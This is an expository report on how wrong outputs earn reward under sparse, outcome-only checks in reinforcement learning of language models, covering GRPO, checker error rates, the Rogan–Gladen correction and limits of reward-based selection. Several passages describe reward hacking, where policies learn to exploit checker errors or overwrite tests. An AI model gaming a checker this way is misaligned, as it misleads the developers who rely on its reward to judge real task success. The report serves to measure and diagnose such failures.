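# Spurious success under sparse rewards: how wrong outputs earn reward and what that does to learned policies

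## Sparse rewards and the wrong outputs that earn them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by having it try a task many times and making whatever earned a reward more likely. When developers train language models this way on mathematics or programming, the reward often comes once, at the end of each try, after an automatic check of the result. Some tries, called spurious successes, pass the check without doing the task properly, and training reinforces them like any other success.

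*Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. A system receives a medal table of seven nations and is asked which nation won the most silver medals. It must write a short database-style program, and it earns a reward of 1 if running the program on the table returns the right answer, the USA. One program finds the row with the most silver and returns the nation. Another finds the row with the most gold, and a third finds the row with the smallest rank number. Because the USA leads on all three measures (12 silver, 10 gold, rank 1), all three programs earn the reward, though only the one that looks at silver answers the question. If China had 13 silver medals instead of 11, the silver program would return China, while the other two would still return the USA.

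Researchers call the system in training a *policy*. It is best thought of as a probability distribution over outputs. Given the medal question, the policy has some chance of writing each possible program. One draw from that distribution is an *attempt* (called a "rollout" or "trajectory" in many papers). An attempt can be a short program, a long written solution to a maths problem, or a series of web searches that ends in an answer.

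The *checker*, called a "verifier" in much of the literature, is whatever decides the reward. For the medal question, it compares the attempt with a stored answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on checker errors, sorts checkers by what they compare an attempt with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it equals a reference. Execution-based checkers run the output, for instance by running a program against a set of tests. Model-based checkers are language models that read the attempt and give a verdict.

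A *sparse reward* arrives only at the end of an attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term in this sense, which is about timing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it for frequency, to mean that almost everything the system might do earns 0. A four-option exam question is sparse only in timing, because a blind guesser earns the reward a quarter of the time. Timing is what matters for spurious success, because checking only the final result cannot show how the attempt got there. Agarwal and colleagues use a separate term, *underspecified*, for a reward that does not distinguish purposeful from accidental success.

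### Why designers pay only for results

Checking a result usually takes much less effort than checking the work behind it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, and found that getting final answers right took fewer labels with feedback on the answers. Getting the reasoning steps right as well required feedback on the steps, or some approximation of it.

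Another argument for sparse rewards is that they leave the model free to find its own way of reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek based the reward for its reasoning model R1-Zero on the final answer and put no constraint on the content of the reasoning, because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. For mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the key. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. A second reward, for following the required response format, carried equal weight. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. Sparse rewards can therefore work very well, and the problems described in the rest of this report are not a case against using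 them.

DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards over learned reward models partly because it had seen the learned models gamed in large training runs and retraining them was expensive. Many in the field went further and assumed that rule-based rewards are hard to game. Gupta and Joshi object that a checker is itself a program, and sometimes another model, that can also fail. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

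Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observe in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a checker that always returns the correct verdict is often too expensive or impossible to build. A designer who has already given up checking the process may therefore also settle for a less expensive check of the result, such as a small judging model instead of a large one.

### How a reward changes the policy

The training method that recurs through this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It works in rounds:

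1. The policy makes several attempts at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, *DeepSeek-R1* 16.
2. The checker gives each attempt its reward.
3. The method averages the rewards within the group. Each attempt's *advantage* is its own reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group.
4. An update to the policy makes attempts with a positive advantage likelier and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

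GRPO limits abrupt policy changes in two ways. It caps how much any one update can gain from changing a probability, and it penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Comparing attempts with each other avoids the need to train a second network. PPO, an older method, trains such a network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward as that estimate.

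If four of 16 attempts at the medal question return the USA, the average reward is 0.25. Each of the four gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the other twelve gets about −0.58. If only one of the 16 attempts is rewarded, its advantage rises to 3.87, as Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, so training strongly reinforces a rare success.

If three of the four rewarded programs used gold and one used silver, all four would still get the same advantage, because the method has no other information to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues make the same point about an exam question that one attempt reasons through and another guesses, and Gupta and Joshi write more generally that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". When the reward comes only at the end of an attempt, GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in that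 attempt the same advantage, so it doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. If a solution makes an error in its third line and a second error in its fifth that cancels the first, the update makes both errors more likely, along with the rest of the solution.

### What sparse rewards cost

If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing about the task from that question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) calculates how often this happens. If S is the chance that one attempt earns reward and G is the number of attempts in a group, all of them fail with probability (1 − S)^G. At one success per thousand attempts and groups of 16, every attempt fails in about 98.4% of groups. When S is small, the chance of at least one success in a group is close to G × S, so doubling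 a tiny success rate nearly doubles the number of useful groups.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) deliberately studied training without reward, using the task of finding the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named tip. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, a small 1.5-billion-parameter language model never sampled a correct path, and plain training didn't help. Three methods meant for hard problems also failed, two that credit individual steps and one that encourages varied attempts. On graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the same model began with about 20% success, it learned the task with every method.

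Mixing in easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, did help, with no change to the algorithm. But the result depended on which easy graphs were used. With two-branch graphs in the mix, the policy often explored two branches and then committed to an answer, which works on a two-branch graph but not on a ten-branch one, and the training reward stuck near one half. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found a similar effect of task difficulty in models that generate video. A success-or-failure reward was enough on mazes, which the untrained model could already solve fairly often, but gave little useful signal on the puzzles FlowFree and Sokoban, where the model almost never succeeded early on.

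A capable policy can still earn zero reward if the program that extracts answers from its responses is faulty. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to failed training runs, lists this program among the first things to inspect when the reward stays at zero.

Spurious successes also matter more when true successes are rare. Suppose a policy does the task correctly once in a thousand attempts, and the checker accepts one in a hundred of its wrong attempts. The measured success rate, which counts both, is about 1.1%. Training is no longer stuck, because fewer groups of attempts go entirely unrewarded, but roughly ten out of every eleven rewarded attempts are wrong.

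### Wrong results and wrong routes

A wrong result can earn reward if the checker accepts it. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found that one answer checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. Similarly, a program that fails on some input can still pass its test suite if no test tries that input.

The gold-medal program is a different case because it reaches the right result by the wrong method. Research on turning questions into programs calls these "spurious programs", which *From Language to Programs* (2017) describes as producing the correct output for the wrong reasons. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016) gives the example of a program that is asked where someone died and looks up their place of birth, which is correct only because the two places are the same. In mathematics, the usual causes are guessing and skipped reasoning, which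 earn the same reward as a sound solution, as *FAPO* (2025) points out. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) treats such cases as the main weakness of checking final answers, but acknowledges that its own test set, MATH, probably exaggerates the problem.

Guesses might earn reward on MATH because many of its answers are small whole numbers. Wang and colleagues sorted about 7,400 MATH training problems by the form of their answers, and 24% had a whole number between −10 and 10 as the answer. On those problems, a random guess in that range is correct one time in 21. A language model's guesses are seldom random, so it probably guesses correctly more often.

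Comparing answers with the key more accurately will catch wrong results but not wrong routes, since a wrong route that earns reward does produce an answer that matches the key. But the distinction depends on what counts as the result. The gold program has the right result if the result is the answer "USA". If the result is instead the program itself, then it is a bad program that passed a test suite of one table, and a second table might well expose it. Agarwal and colleagues remark that underspecified rewards are a less serious problem in tasks where each program must fit several input-output pairs.

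Someone has to decide what counts as correct, and Gupta and Joshi rightly say that the usual standard, a correct final answer, "is already a choice". A *true path* is an attempt that does the intended task correctly, and only the designer can say what that task is. In a second example from Agarwal and colleagues, an agent in a small maze receives the instruction "Right Up Up Right" and earns 1 if it ends on the goal square. It can follow the instruction, step left and back before following it, or go up, right, right, up. All three are true paths if the designer wants the agent on the goal square, and then there is no spurious success, but only the literal execution is a true path if the designer wants an agent that follows instructions.

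The designer has to decide what counts as correct before counting spurious successes. Depending on that standard, either all four of the rewarded medal programs above are correct or only one is, so a figure for spurious success means little unless the standard is stated with it. The sensible standard depends on the use. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* suggests that right answers are enough when a user can quickly confirm them, and that the reasoning matters when the user must rely on it, as when an answer is of little use without its sources.

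### Coincidence, exploitation and reward hacking

At the start of training, the policy occasionally writes the gold program because gold and silver are both columns in a medal table. Earlier rewards have not taught it to do this, so any reward it earns this way is a *coincidence*. If the same nation leads in both gold and silver in most training tables, the updates described above will make the policy write the gold program more often. This is *exploitation*, and it does not require the policy to intend anything or understand the checker. The same program on the same question can be a coincidence in the first round and an exploit hundreds of rounds later, so a single rewarded error seldom shows which it is. Telling them apart requires checking whether the error becomes more frequent during training.

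Whether spurious success can grow depends on the kind of checker error behind it. Egashira and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. A *random error* occurs independently of what the attempt contains, so the policy cannot make it more likely. A systematic error, or *persistent error*, depends on the question and the output, so it recurs whenever the same kind of wrong output appears, such as an answer close to the true one or a response that contains a certain word. A persistent error is an *exploitable error* if the policy can learn to produce more of the outputs that trigger it. Some persistent errors never become exploitable because the policy produces those outputs too rarely for training to reinforce them.

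A typical warning sign of exploitation is a reward that rises while an independent measure of task performance stalls or drops. Verma reports a run where the reward climbed for 1,302 steps as accuracy fell.

*Reward hacking*, the older and broader term, means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Egashira and colleagues treat training failures caused by systematic checker errors, especially wrongly accepted outputs, as a special case of it. Exploitation is therefore a form of reward hacking, but a single lucky guess on an exam question hardly counts, because the policy's behaviour has not shifted toward the reward.

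Reward hacking also includes cases without a sparse reward or a faulty check. The reward may be a graded score from a learned model of human preferences. DeepSeek used such a score for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, having found that longer use could lead to hacking. The system may also tamper with the checker itself, for instance by overwriting the tests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a user who rewards an agent for making as many paper clips as possible. The count of paper clips can be accurate, but the fault lies in what the user asked for.

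## Splitting measured success into true and spurious parts

Once the designer has settled what counts as correct, every attempt either follows a true path or misses it, and three probabilities decide how often attempts earn reward. The *true-path probability*, p, is the chance that an attempt follows a true path. The *acceptance rate*, t, is the chance that the checker rewards an attempt that follows one. The *spurious-success rate*, f, is the chance that the checker rewards an attempt that doesn't. *Measured success*, S, is the chance that an attempt earns reward at all. A rewarded attempt is either on a true path or off it, so the law of total probability gives S as the sum of the two cases:

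S = pt + (1 − p)f

The product (1 − p)f is the *spurious-success term*, the part of measured success that comes from wrong attempts. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts with p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. About 200 attempts follow a true path, and 180 of them earn reward. Of the other 800, 40 earn reward anyway. Measured success S is 22%, and the *precision*, the share of rewarded attempts that are correct, is pt/S = 180/220, or about 82%.

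The formula holds whether the designer requires only a correct result or also a correct route, but the values of p and f change. Of the 16 attempts at the medal question, four return the USA, and only one of those looks at silver. Measured success is 25% under either requirement. If the right answer is enough, p is 4/16 and f is 0. If the program must also look at silver, p is 1/16 and f is 3/15.

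When the standard covers how the answer was reached, t is often 1 or close to it, since a sound solution normally ends in the answer in the key. With t = 1, the formula becomes S = p + (1 − p)f. Wang and colleagues write this case as p_q = p_r + (1 − p_r)p_g, where p_r is the chance of reaching the correct answer by reasoning and p_g is the chance of reaching it any other way. Because p_r requires a correct answer, an attempt with careful reasoning but an arithmetic mistake counts toward 1 − p_r.

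Since t and 1 − p are both at most 1, S is at most p + f. This bound holds for any value of t and any cause of the checker's errors. If 60% of attempts earn reward and f is 5%, at least 55% of attempts follow a true path.

### How far measured success strays from true success

The formula can be rearranged as S = f + (t − f)p, which is a straight line in p. S equals f for a policy that never does the task properly and t for one that always does. The slope, t − f, is *Youden's index* (J), a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. If J is 0.6, a true improvement of 10 percentage points raises measured success by only 6 points.

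Measured success can therefore be too low as well as too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out the direction of the error when a language model grades answers. In the notation used here, S overstates p when p is below f/(f + 1 − t) and understates it when p is above that value. The paper's example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, which puts the threshold at 0.75. Measured success under this judge is too high for a weak policy and too low for a very strong one. If t is 1, measured success never understates p.

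Precision depends on the ratio of correct to wrong attempts among those rewarded, which is pt/((1 − p)f). When t = 1, this ratio equals 1 at p = f/(1 + f), which is only slightly below f when f is small. As a rule of thumb, most rewarded attempts are wrong once p falls below f.

For multiple-choice questions with k options, Wang and colleagues set f to 1/k and get a precision of p/(p + (1 − p)/k). They call this precision small whenever p is comparable to 1/k or below it. That is an overstatement for p near 1/k, since with four options and p = 0.25 the precision is still 57%. It drops to 17% at p = 0.05. They also derive a lower bound of 1 − f/S on the precision, which requires only f and S.

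### Working back from rewards to true success

A training log records S, while the designer wants p. Solving the formula for p gives

p = (S − f)/(t − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. They showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate. A person with the disease corresponds to an attempt on a true path, and a positive test corresponds to a reward. The test's sensitivity is t, and its specificity is 1 − f.

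In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. The corrected prevalence is (0.053 − 0.031)/(0.941 − 0.031), or 2.4%. More than half of the positive results were therefore probably false, even though the test gives the correct result for about 97% of people without the virus.

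The same arithmetic applies to a policy. Suppose a policy answers four-option questions, guesses blindly whenever it doesn't find the answer by reasoning, and earns reward on 30% of the questions. Then t is 1 and f is 0.25, so p = 0.05/0.75, or about 0.067, and the precision is about 22%. The policy finds the answer by reasoning on one question in 15, and nearly four in five of its rewards are for guesses.

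That estimate depends heavily on the guesses being blind. If the policy's habits in picking options lowered f to 0.20, p would be 0.125, almost twice as high. If it could always rule out one wrong option before guessing, f would be 1/3 and the formula would give −0.05. A negative probability is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. Edwards and colleagues explain that the correction gives values below 0 or above 1 when no true prevalence could have produced the observed rate, given the assumed sensitivity and specificity. With t above f, this happens when S is lower than f or higher than t. A result between 0 and 1 can still come from wrong inputs.

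The correction also fails if t equals f. The checker then rewards correct and wrong attempts at the same rate, so S equals f whatever p is, and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which uses the correction for language models that grade answers, also requires t − f to differ from zero. Edwards and colleagues report that Rogan and Gladen argued a procedure only deserves the name "test" if t is greater than f. When t is greater than f, precision is always higher than p, so a rewarded attempt is more likely to be correct than an attempt picked at random. When t is less than f, the checker rewards wrong attempts at a higher rate than correct ones, but the correction still works because the reward rate still depends on whether an attempt is correct.

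### How precise the correction is

In practice, somebody has to estimate t and f by checking attempts by hand. If S comes from n attempts, t from m₁ correct attempts and f from m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected p is approximately

[S(1 − S)/n + p²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (t − f)²

Every source of uncertainty has a larger effect as t − f shrinks, and running more attempts reduces only the part from S. When p is small, almost all of the uncertainty about f counts, but very little of the uncertainty about t does. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample, then dividing the remaining labelling between correct and wrong answers according to which error rate contributes more uncertainty.

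In the HIV survey, the corrected prevalence of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible both with no infections and with a prevalence above 5.3%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which the validation study based on only 32 people without HIV.

The problem is worse for a policy that rarely succeeds. Suppose p is 0.1%, f is 1% and t is 1, as in the previous section's example of rare success. To distinguish p from zero, a designer would need to know f to within about 0.05 percentage points, which by the variance formula means checking roughly 40,000 wrong attempts by hand. Checking only the attempts that earned reward takes much less work. Multiplying S by the precision gives pt, without needing to know f. Reading 100 rewarded attempts would turn up around nine correct ones, enough to estimate pt to within about a third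 of its value. Finding 100 rewarded attempts takes some 9,000 attempts in total, but the checker sorts those automatically.

Sometimes a designer knows only an upper limit on f, f_max. For example, if the checker rejects all of 300 randomly chosen wrong attempts, f is below about 1% with 95% confidence. With t = 1, the corrected p falls as f rises, so p lies between (S − f_max)/(1 − f_max) and S. For S = 0.30 and f_max = 0.05, that range is 0.26 to 0.30. For f_max = 0.25, it is 0.067 to 0.30, which is too wide to be of much use. If f_max is as large as S, the lower limit is zero, and the rewards alone don't show that the policy has ever done the task properly.

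If the checker rejects some correct attempts, the lower limit remains valid because these rejections only hide true successes, but the upper limit no longer holds. For instance, if the checker accepts at least 80% of correct attempts, p could be as high as S/0.8.

### Long tasks

The gap between measured and true success matters most for tasks with many steps. If a policy gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, and one wrong step makes the attempt incorrect, the true-path probability over L steps is p = q^L. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses a model of this kind, a tree of possible actions with a single correct path, to analyse how many samples a policy needs when reward arrives only at the end.

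The table shows what happens to a policy that gets 90% of steps right when the checker rewards all correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones.

| Steps (L) | True-path probability (p) | Measured success (S) | Share of rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.362 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.139 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 79% |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.020 | 99.9% |

At 50 steps, four-fifths of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The checker's error rate is the same in every row. At 100 steps, someone who looked only at S would think the policy succeeds once in 50 tries, but it actually succeeds about once in 38,000.

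Wrong attempts make up half of the rewarded ones when a task takes about 37 steps. A checker with one-tenth the error rate moves this point only to 59 steps, because the chance of a correct attempt shrinks exponentially with length, so each tenfold reduction in the checker's error rate adds the same 22 steps. Halving the policy's errors helps more on long tasks, since raising its reliability from 90% to 95% per step moves the point to about 77 steps.

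This calculation assumes that agents never recover from a mistake. Real agents can often notice a mistake and recover, so q^L may understate p. The calculation also assumes that every task has the same success rate per step. If half the tasks have q = 0.99 and the other half 0.81, the average is still 0.9, but about 30% of 50-step attempts succeed instead of 0.5%, and nearly all the successes are on the easier half.

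The table also holds f at 2% for every task length, but f may vary with length. A guess at a final multiple-choice answer is equally likely to succeed after five steps or 50. However, Wang and colleagues point out that a search agent with a larger search budget has more ways to reach the correct answer, including through redundant or invalid searches. If the route is judged as well as the answer, f could therefore grow with length. It could also shrink if the reward requires several separate results that are hard to get right by accident. Anyone who uses the formula for long tasks should measure f at that length.

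### What a rise in reward consists of

Training changes p and f together, while the reward curve shows only S. If t stays the same, the change in S between two points in training splits exactly into an effect of p and an effect of f:

S₂ − S₁ = (t − f₂)(p₂ − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(f₂ − f₁)

The change in p is multiplied by t − f₂ rather than t, because an attempt that moves onto a true path might have earned reward anyway. The change in f is multiplied by 1 − p₁, because only attempts off the true path can benefit from a higher f.

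Suppose p stays at 0.2 throughout training while f rises from 0.05 to 0.5, with t = 1. Measured success S rises from 0.24 to 0.60, but the policy is no better at the task, because the whole 36-point gain comes from f. S would still have risen, from 0.43 to 0.60, if the policy had become worse and p had fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 over the same run.

When p and f both change, the split is exact but not unique. Using the old f for the effect of p and the new p for the effect of f gives (t − f₁)(p₂ − p₁) + (1 − p₂)(f₂ − f₁), which has the same total. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while f rises from 0.05 to 0.5, S rises by 46 points. The effect of p is 10 points in the version above and 19 points in this one. The 9-point difference is the product of the two changes, and no fact determines whether to attribute it to p or f. Any report of such a split should therefore include the formula used.

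The value of f can rise even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the checker. If 80 of every 100 attempts are wrong, and the checker rejects 76 with obvious mistakes and accepts 4 with subtle ones, then f is 4/80, or 0.05. If training then corrects 72 of the attempts with obvious mistakes, 8 wrong attempts remain. The checker still accepts 4 of them, so f rises to 0.5. The split attributes half of the 72-point gain to f, even though every additional reward went to a correct attempt.

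It therefore helps to track the spurious-success term, (1 − p)f, alongside f. The term grows from 0.04 to 0.40 in the example with p fixed at 0.2, but stays at 0.04 in the example with the obvious mistakes. Growth in the term means that a larger share of all attempts is wrong but rewarded, which is what exploitation would produce.

The acceptance rate t can change too, and the split then needs a third part, p₁(t₂ − t₁), with t₂ in place of t. A policy that solves half its problems but often formats its answers in a way the checker can't parse might have t = 0.6. If it learns the expected format and t rises to 0.95, S goes up by 17.5 points while p stays at 0.5. The gain isn't spurious, because the added reward goes to correct answers, but the policy solves no more problems than before.

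### Why f is not a constant of the checker

A figure such as "this checker accepts 2% of wrong answers" is incomplete without the policy it was measured on, because f is an average over the wrong outputs that a particular policy produces. If a(y) is the chance that the checker rewards a wrong output y, then f is the sum, over all wrong outputs, of a(y) times y's share of the policy's wrong attempts. So f depends on both the checker, which determines a(y), and the policy, which determines the shares.

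With random errors, a(y) is the same for every wrong output, so f stays constant as the policy changes. But f can change a lot when errors are persistent, even if the checker is fixed. In one run by Egashira and colleagues, where the checker accepted answers close enough to the true one, f reached nearly 1 by about step 50.

The dependence on the policy also appears without training. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models both to produce answers and to check them without an answer key, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. When stronger models produced the answers, the checkers accepted substantially more of the wrong ones, while t rose only slightly. For one such checker, Gupta and Joshi cite a rise in f from 0.32 to 0.83. The study compares different models, so it doesn't show how fast f changes during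 a training run. But it is a reason not to measure f once, on whatever wrong answers are available, and use that value for every policy.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) also concludes that anyone measuring the false-accept rate must use the generator's own errors, not synthetic ones or those of another model. A checker might reject almost every randomly corrupted solution and still accept the mistakes a given policy tends to make. In training, this means taking fresh samples of wrong attempts as the policy changes, which is much more work than a single audit at the start.

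Reusing old error rates can do more harm than leaving S uncorrected. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased when the share of correct answers changes between the hand-labelled sample and the test, provided that the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when that condition fails. A larger model, Mistral Large, judged the answers of two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

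Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer excluded a lead, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. On mathematics questions, where J was more similar for the two models, the correction with shared error rates still turned a near-tie into a 9-point deficit for Gemma.

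A small error in f shifts the estimate of p by about (1 − p)/J times as much, in the opposite direction. If J is 0.1 and p is low, overestimating f by one percentage point lowers the estimate of p by nearly ten percentage points.

Fiedler tested an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the accuracy in a hand-labelled sample of each model's answers and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, giving them less weight when J is low. It put Gemma ahead in biology, though by about 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8. So no statistical adjustment fully made up for a judge that could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones.

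Fiedler compared two finished models, but the same problem arises when comparing early and late versions of one policy. If training has changed the kinds of mistakes the policy makes, correcting both versions with error rates from the early one could show a gain that never happened or hide one that did.

### Averages over tasks

A training set contains many tasks, each with its own p and f, and averaging these values before using the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose there are two tasks with t = 1. On the easy one, the policy follows a true path 90% of the time and the checker never rewards a wrong attempt. On the hard one, the policy never follows a true path, but half its wrong attempts earn reward. Measured success is 0.90 on the easy task and 0.50 on the hard one, for an average of 0.70. Putting the average p of 0.45 and the average f of 0.25 into the formula gives only 0.59.

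The discrepancy arises because the spurious-success term multiplies f by 1 − p, and here the task with more wrong attempts also has the higher f. In general, the average of the term equals the product of the averages of f and 1 − p, minus the covariance of p and f across tasks. The covariance in this example is −0.1125, so subtracting it adds the missing 0.1125.

Working backwards from the averages is just as unreliable. With S = 0.70 and f = 0.25, the correction gives p = 0.60, but the true average is 0.45. A designer who measured f on each task and took the simple mean would make this mistake even if every measurement were exact.

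The remedy is to pool the wrong attempts from all tasks and compute the share that earned reward. With 100 attempts on each task, 10 are wrong on the easy task and 100 on the hard one, and 50 of those 110 earn reward. The pooled f is therefore about 0.45, and the formula gives the correct value of 0.70. The acceptance rate t should likewise be computed over all correct attempts pooled together. Zhou and colleagues found that their checkers recognized correct answers more reliably on easy problems, which also supply most of the correct answers, so a simple mean over tasks would usually underestimate t.

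The pooled f can change even when f stays the same on each task. As the policy masters the easy task, its few wrong attempts there disappear, and the pooled f rises from 0.45 to 0.50. Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating error rates separately for each group of people when a test's accuracy differs between groups, and the same approach works for tasks. It requires more hand-checking, because each task or group of similar tasks needs its own sample of wrong attempts, but it shows where the spurious successes are. Precision is 64% across both tasks but zero on the hard task, so every attempt that GRPO reinforces on the hard task is wrong.

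## How much true success selection by reward can deliver

Precision is measured on attempts that have already earned reward, but it also limits how good a policy can become by learning from them. The limit is easiest to see when training consists only of selection. The policy makes many attempts at one question, the developer keeps only the rewarded ones, and the policy learns to imitate them. Developers who train models this way usually call it "rejection sampling". Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls it success conditioning and counts DeepSeek-R1 among the systems that used it.

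Let π(y) be the chance that the starting policy produces output y, and a(y) the chance that the checker rewards it. By Bayes' rule, y makes up a share π(y)a(y)/S of the rewarded attempts, so a policy that imitates those attempts perfectly will produce y with that probability. Adding up the shares of all correct outputs gives

true success after one round = pt/S

This is the precision. In the earlier example with p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, one round of selection raises true success from 20% to 82%. The remaining 18% are wrong attempts, which the policy has learned to imitate as faithfully as the correct ones.

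One round of selection changes true success by p(1 − p)(t − f)/S, so it raises true success whenever t is greater than f. Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the measured success rate used to select the attempts. Russo also shows that when this measure is a proxy for what the developer wants, the effect on the real objective depends on the correlation between the two and can be negative. For a single question, the correlation between reward and correctness has the same sign as t − f.

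The formula assumes that the outcome depends only on what the policy does. This holds for a language model writing an answer, since each token just extends the text, but it can fail for an agent whose environment involves chance. Russo points out that a policy can copy the actions in successful attempts but not the luck. For example, if an agent's only available action works half the time, every rewarded attempt may be a true success, but imitating those attempts still succeeds only half the time.

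### Reward with a penalty for change

Reinforcement learning usually changes the policy more gradually than this. It commonly maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy's distribution has moved from the starting one, and a small β allows large changes.

If the checker is deterministic, so that it always gives the same output the same verdict, the solution is simple. The best policy multiplies the probability of every rewarded output by e^(1/β), leaves the unrewarded outputs alone, and rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. Correct outputs that earn reward start with a total probability of pt, and correct outputs that the checker rejects start with p(1 − t). True success at the optimum is therefore

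[pt·e^(1/β) + p(1 − t)] / [S·e^(1/β) + 1 − S]

As β shrinks, e^(1/β) grows without limit and the expression tends to pt/S. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *ROC-n-reroll*: the whole distribution of the optimal policy tends to the one that rejection sampling produces. If t is greater than f, weakening the penalty always raises true success, but never beyond pt/S.

The table gives the optimum for a policy with p = 0.1 and a checker with t = 1 and f = 0.2.

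| Penalty (β) | Measured success | True success |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 10% |
| 1 | 51% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 35% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 36% |

Precision is about 36% in every row. Training can make almost every attempt earn reward, but the checker rewards correct and incorrect passing attempts equally, so the proportion of rewarded attempts that are correct stays the same.

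GRPO has a different objective because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses an idealized version that has no cap on updates and finds the best possible policy in every round. After each round, the policy is still the starting policy with one multiplier for all rewarded outputs and another for all unrewarded ones. The multipliers change from round to round, but the mix of correct and wrong outputs among the rewarded ones stays the same. Mroueh proves that, under mild assumptions, measured success settles above its starting value. For the policy in the table, his recursion with β = 2 settles at a measured success of about 51%, which leaves true success at about 18%.

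### Repeating the selection

A developer can also repeat the selection by having the new policy make fresh attempts and keeping the rewarded ones. Russo leaves the convergence of this procedure as an open problem. The calculation below is new and unpublished, but it needs only Bayes' rule.

Suppose first that all errors are persistent and the checker is deterministic. After one round, the policy produces only outputs that the checker accepts. Later rounds therefore discard nothing, and the policy's true success rate stays at pt/S.

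Random errors have a different effect, because a wrong output that earned reward in one round will probably fail to earn it in the next. Each round keeps a share t of the correct attempts and a share f of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds of a correct attempt by t/f. After n rounds,

odds of a correct attempt = [p/(1 − p)] × (t/f)^n

With p = 0.1, t = 1 and f = 0.2, the odds start at 1 to 9 and grow fivefold each round.

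| Round | True success, persistent errors | Measured success, persistent errors | True success, random errors | Measured success, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 28% | 10% | 28% |
| 1 | 36% | 100% | 36% | 49% |
| 2 | 36% | 100% | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 36% | 100% | 93% | 95% |

The checkers start with the same t and f, so an audit that reported only those two numbers would rate them equally. The reward curve is even more misleading because it looks better in the run that stays at 36%. A jump to 100% after one round shows only that the policy has stopped producing outputs that the checker rejects.

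Random errors affect the penalized objective in a similar way. Over many verdicts, a correct output earns an average reward of t and a wrong one earns f, so the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct attempt by e^((t − f)/β). For the same policy and β = 0.2, true success reaches 86%, compared with 35% when the errors are persistent.

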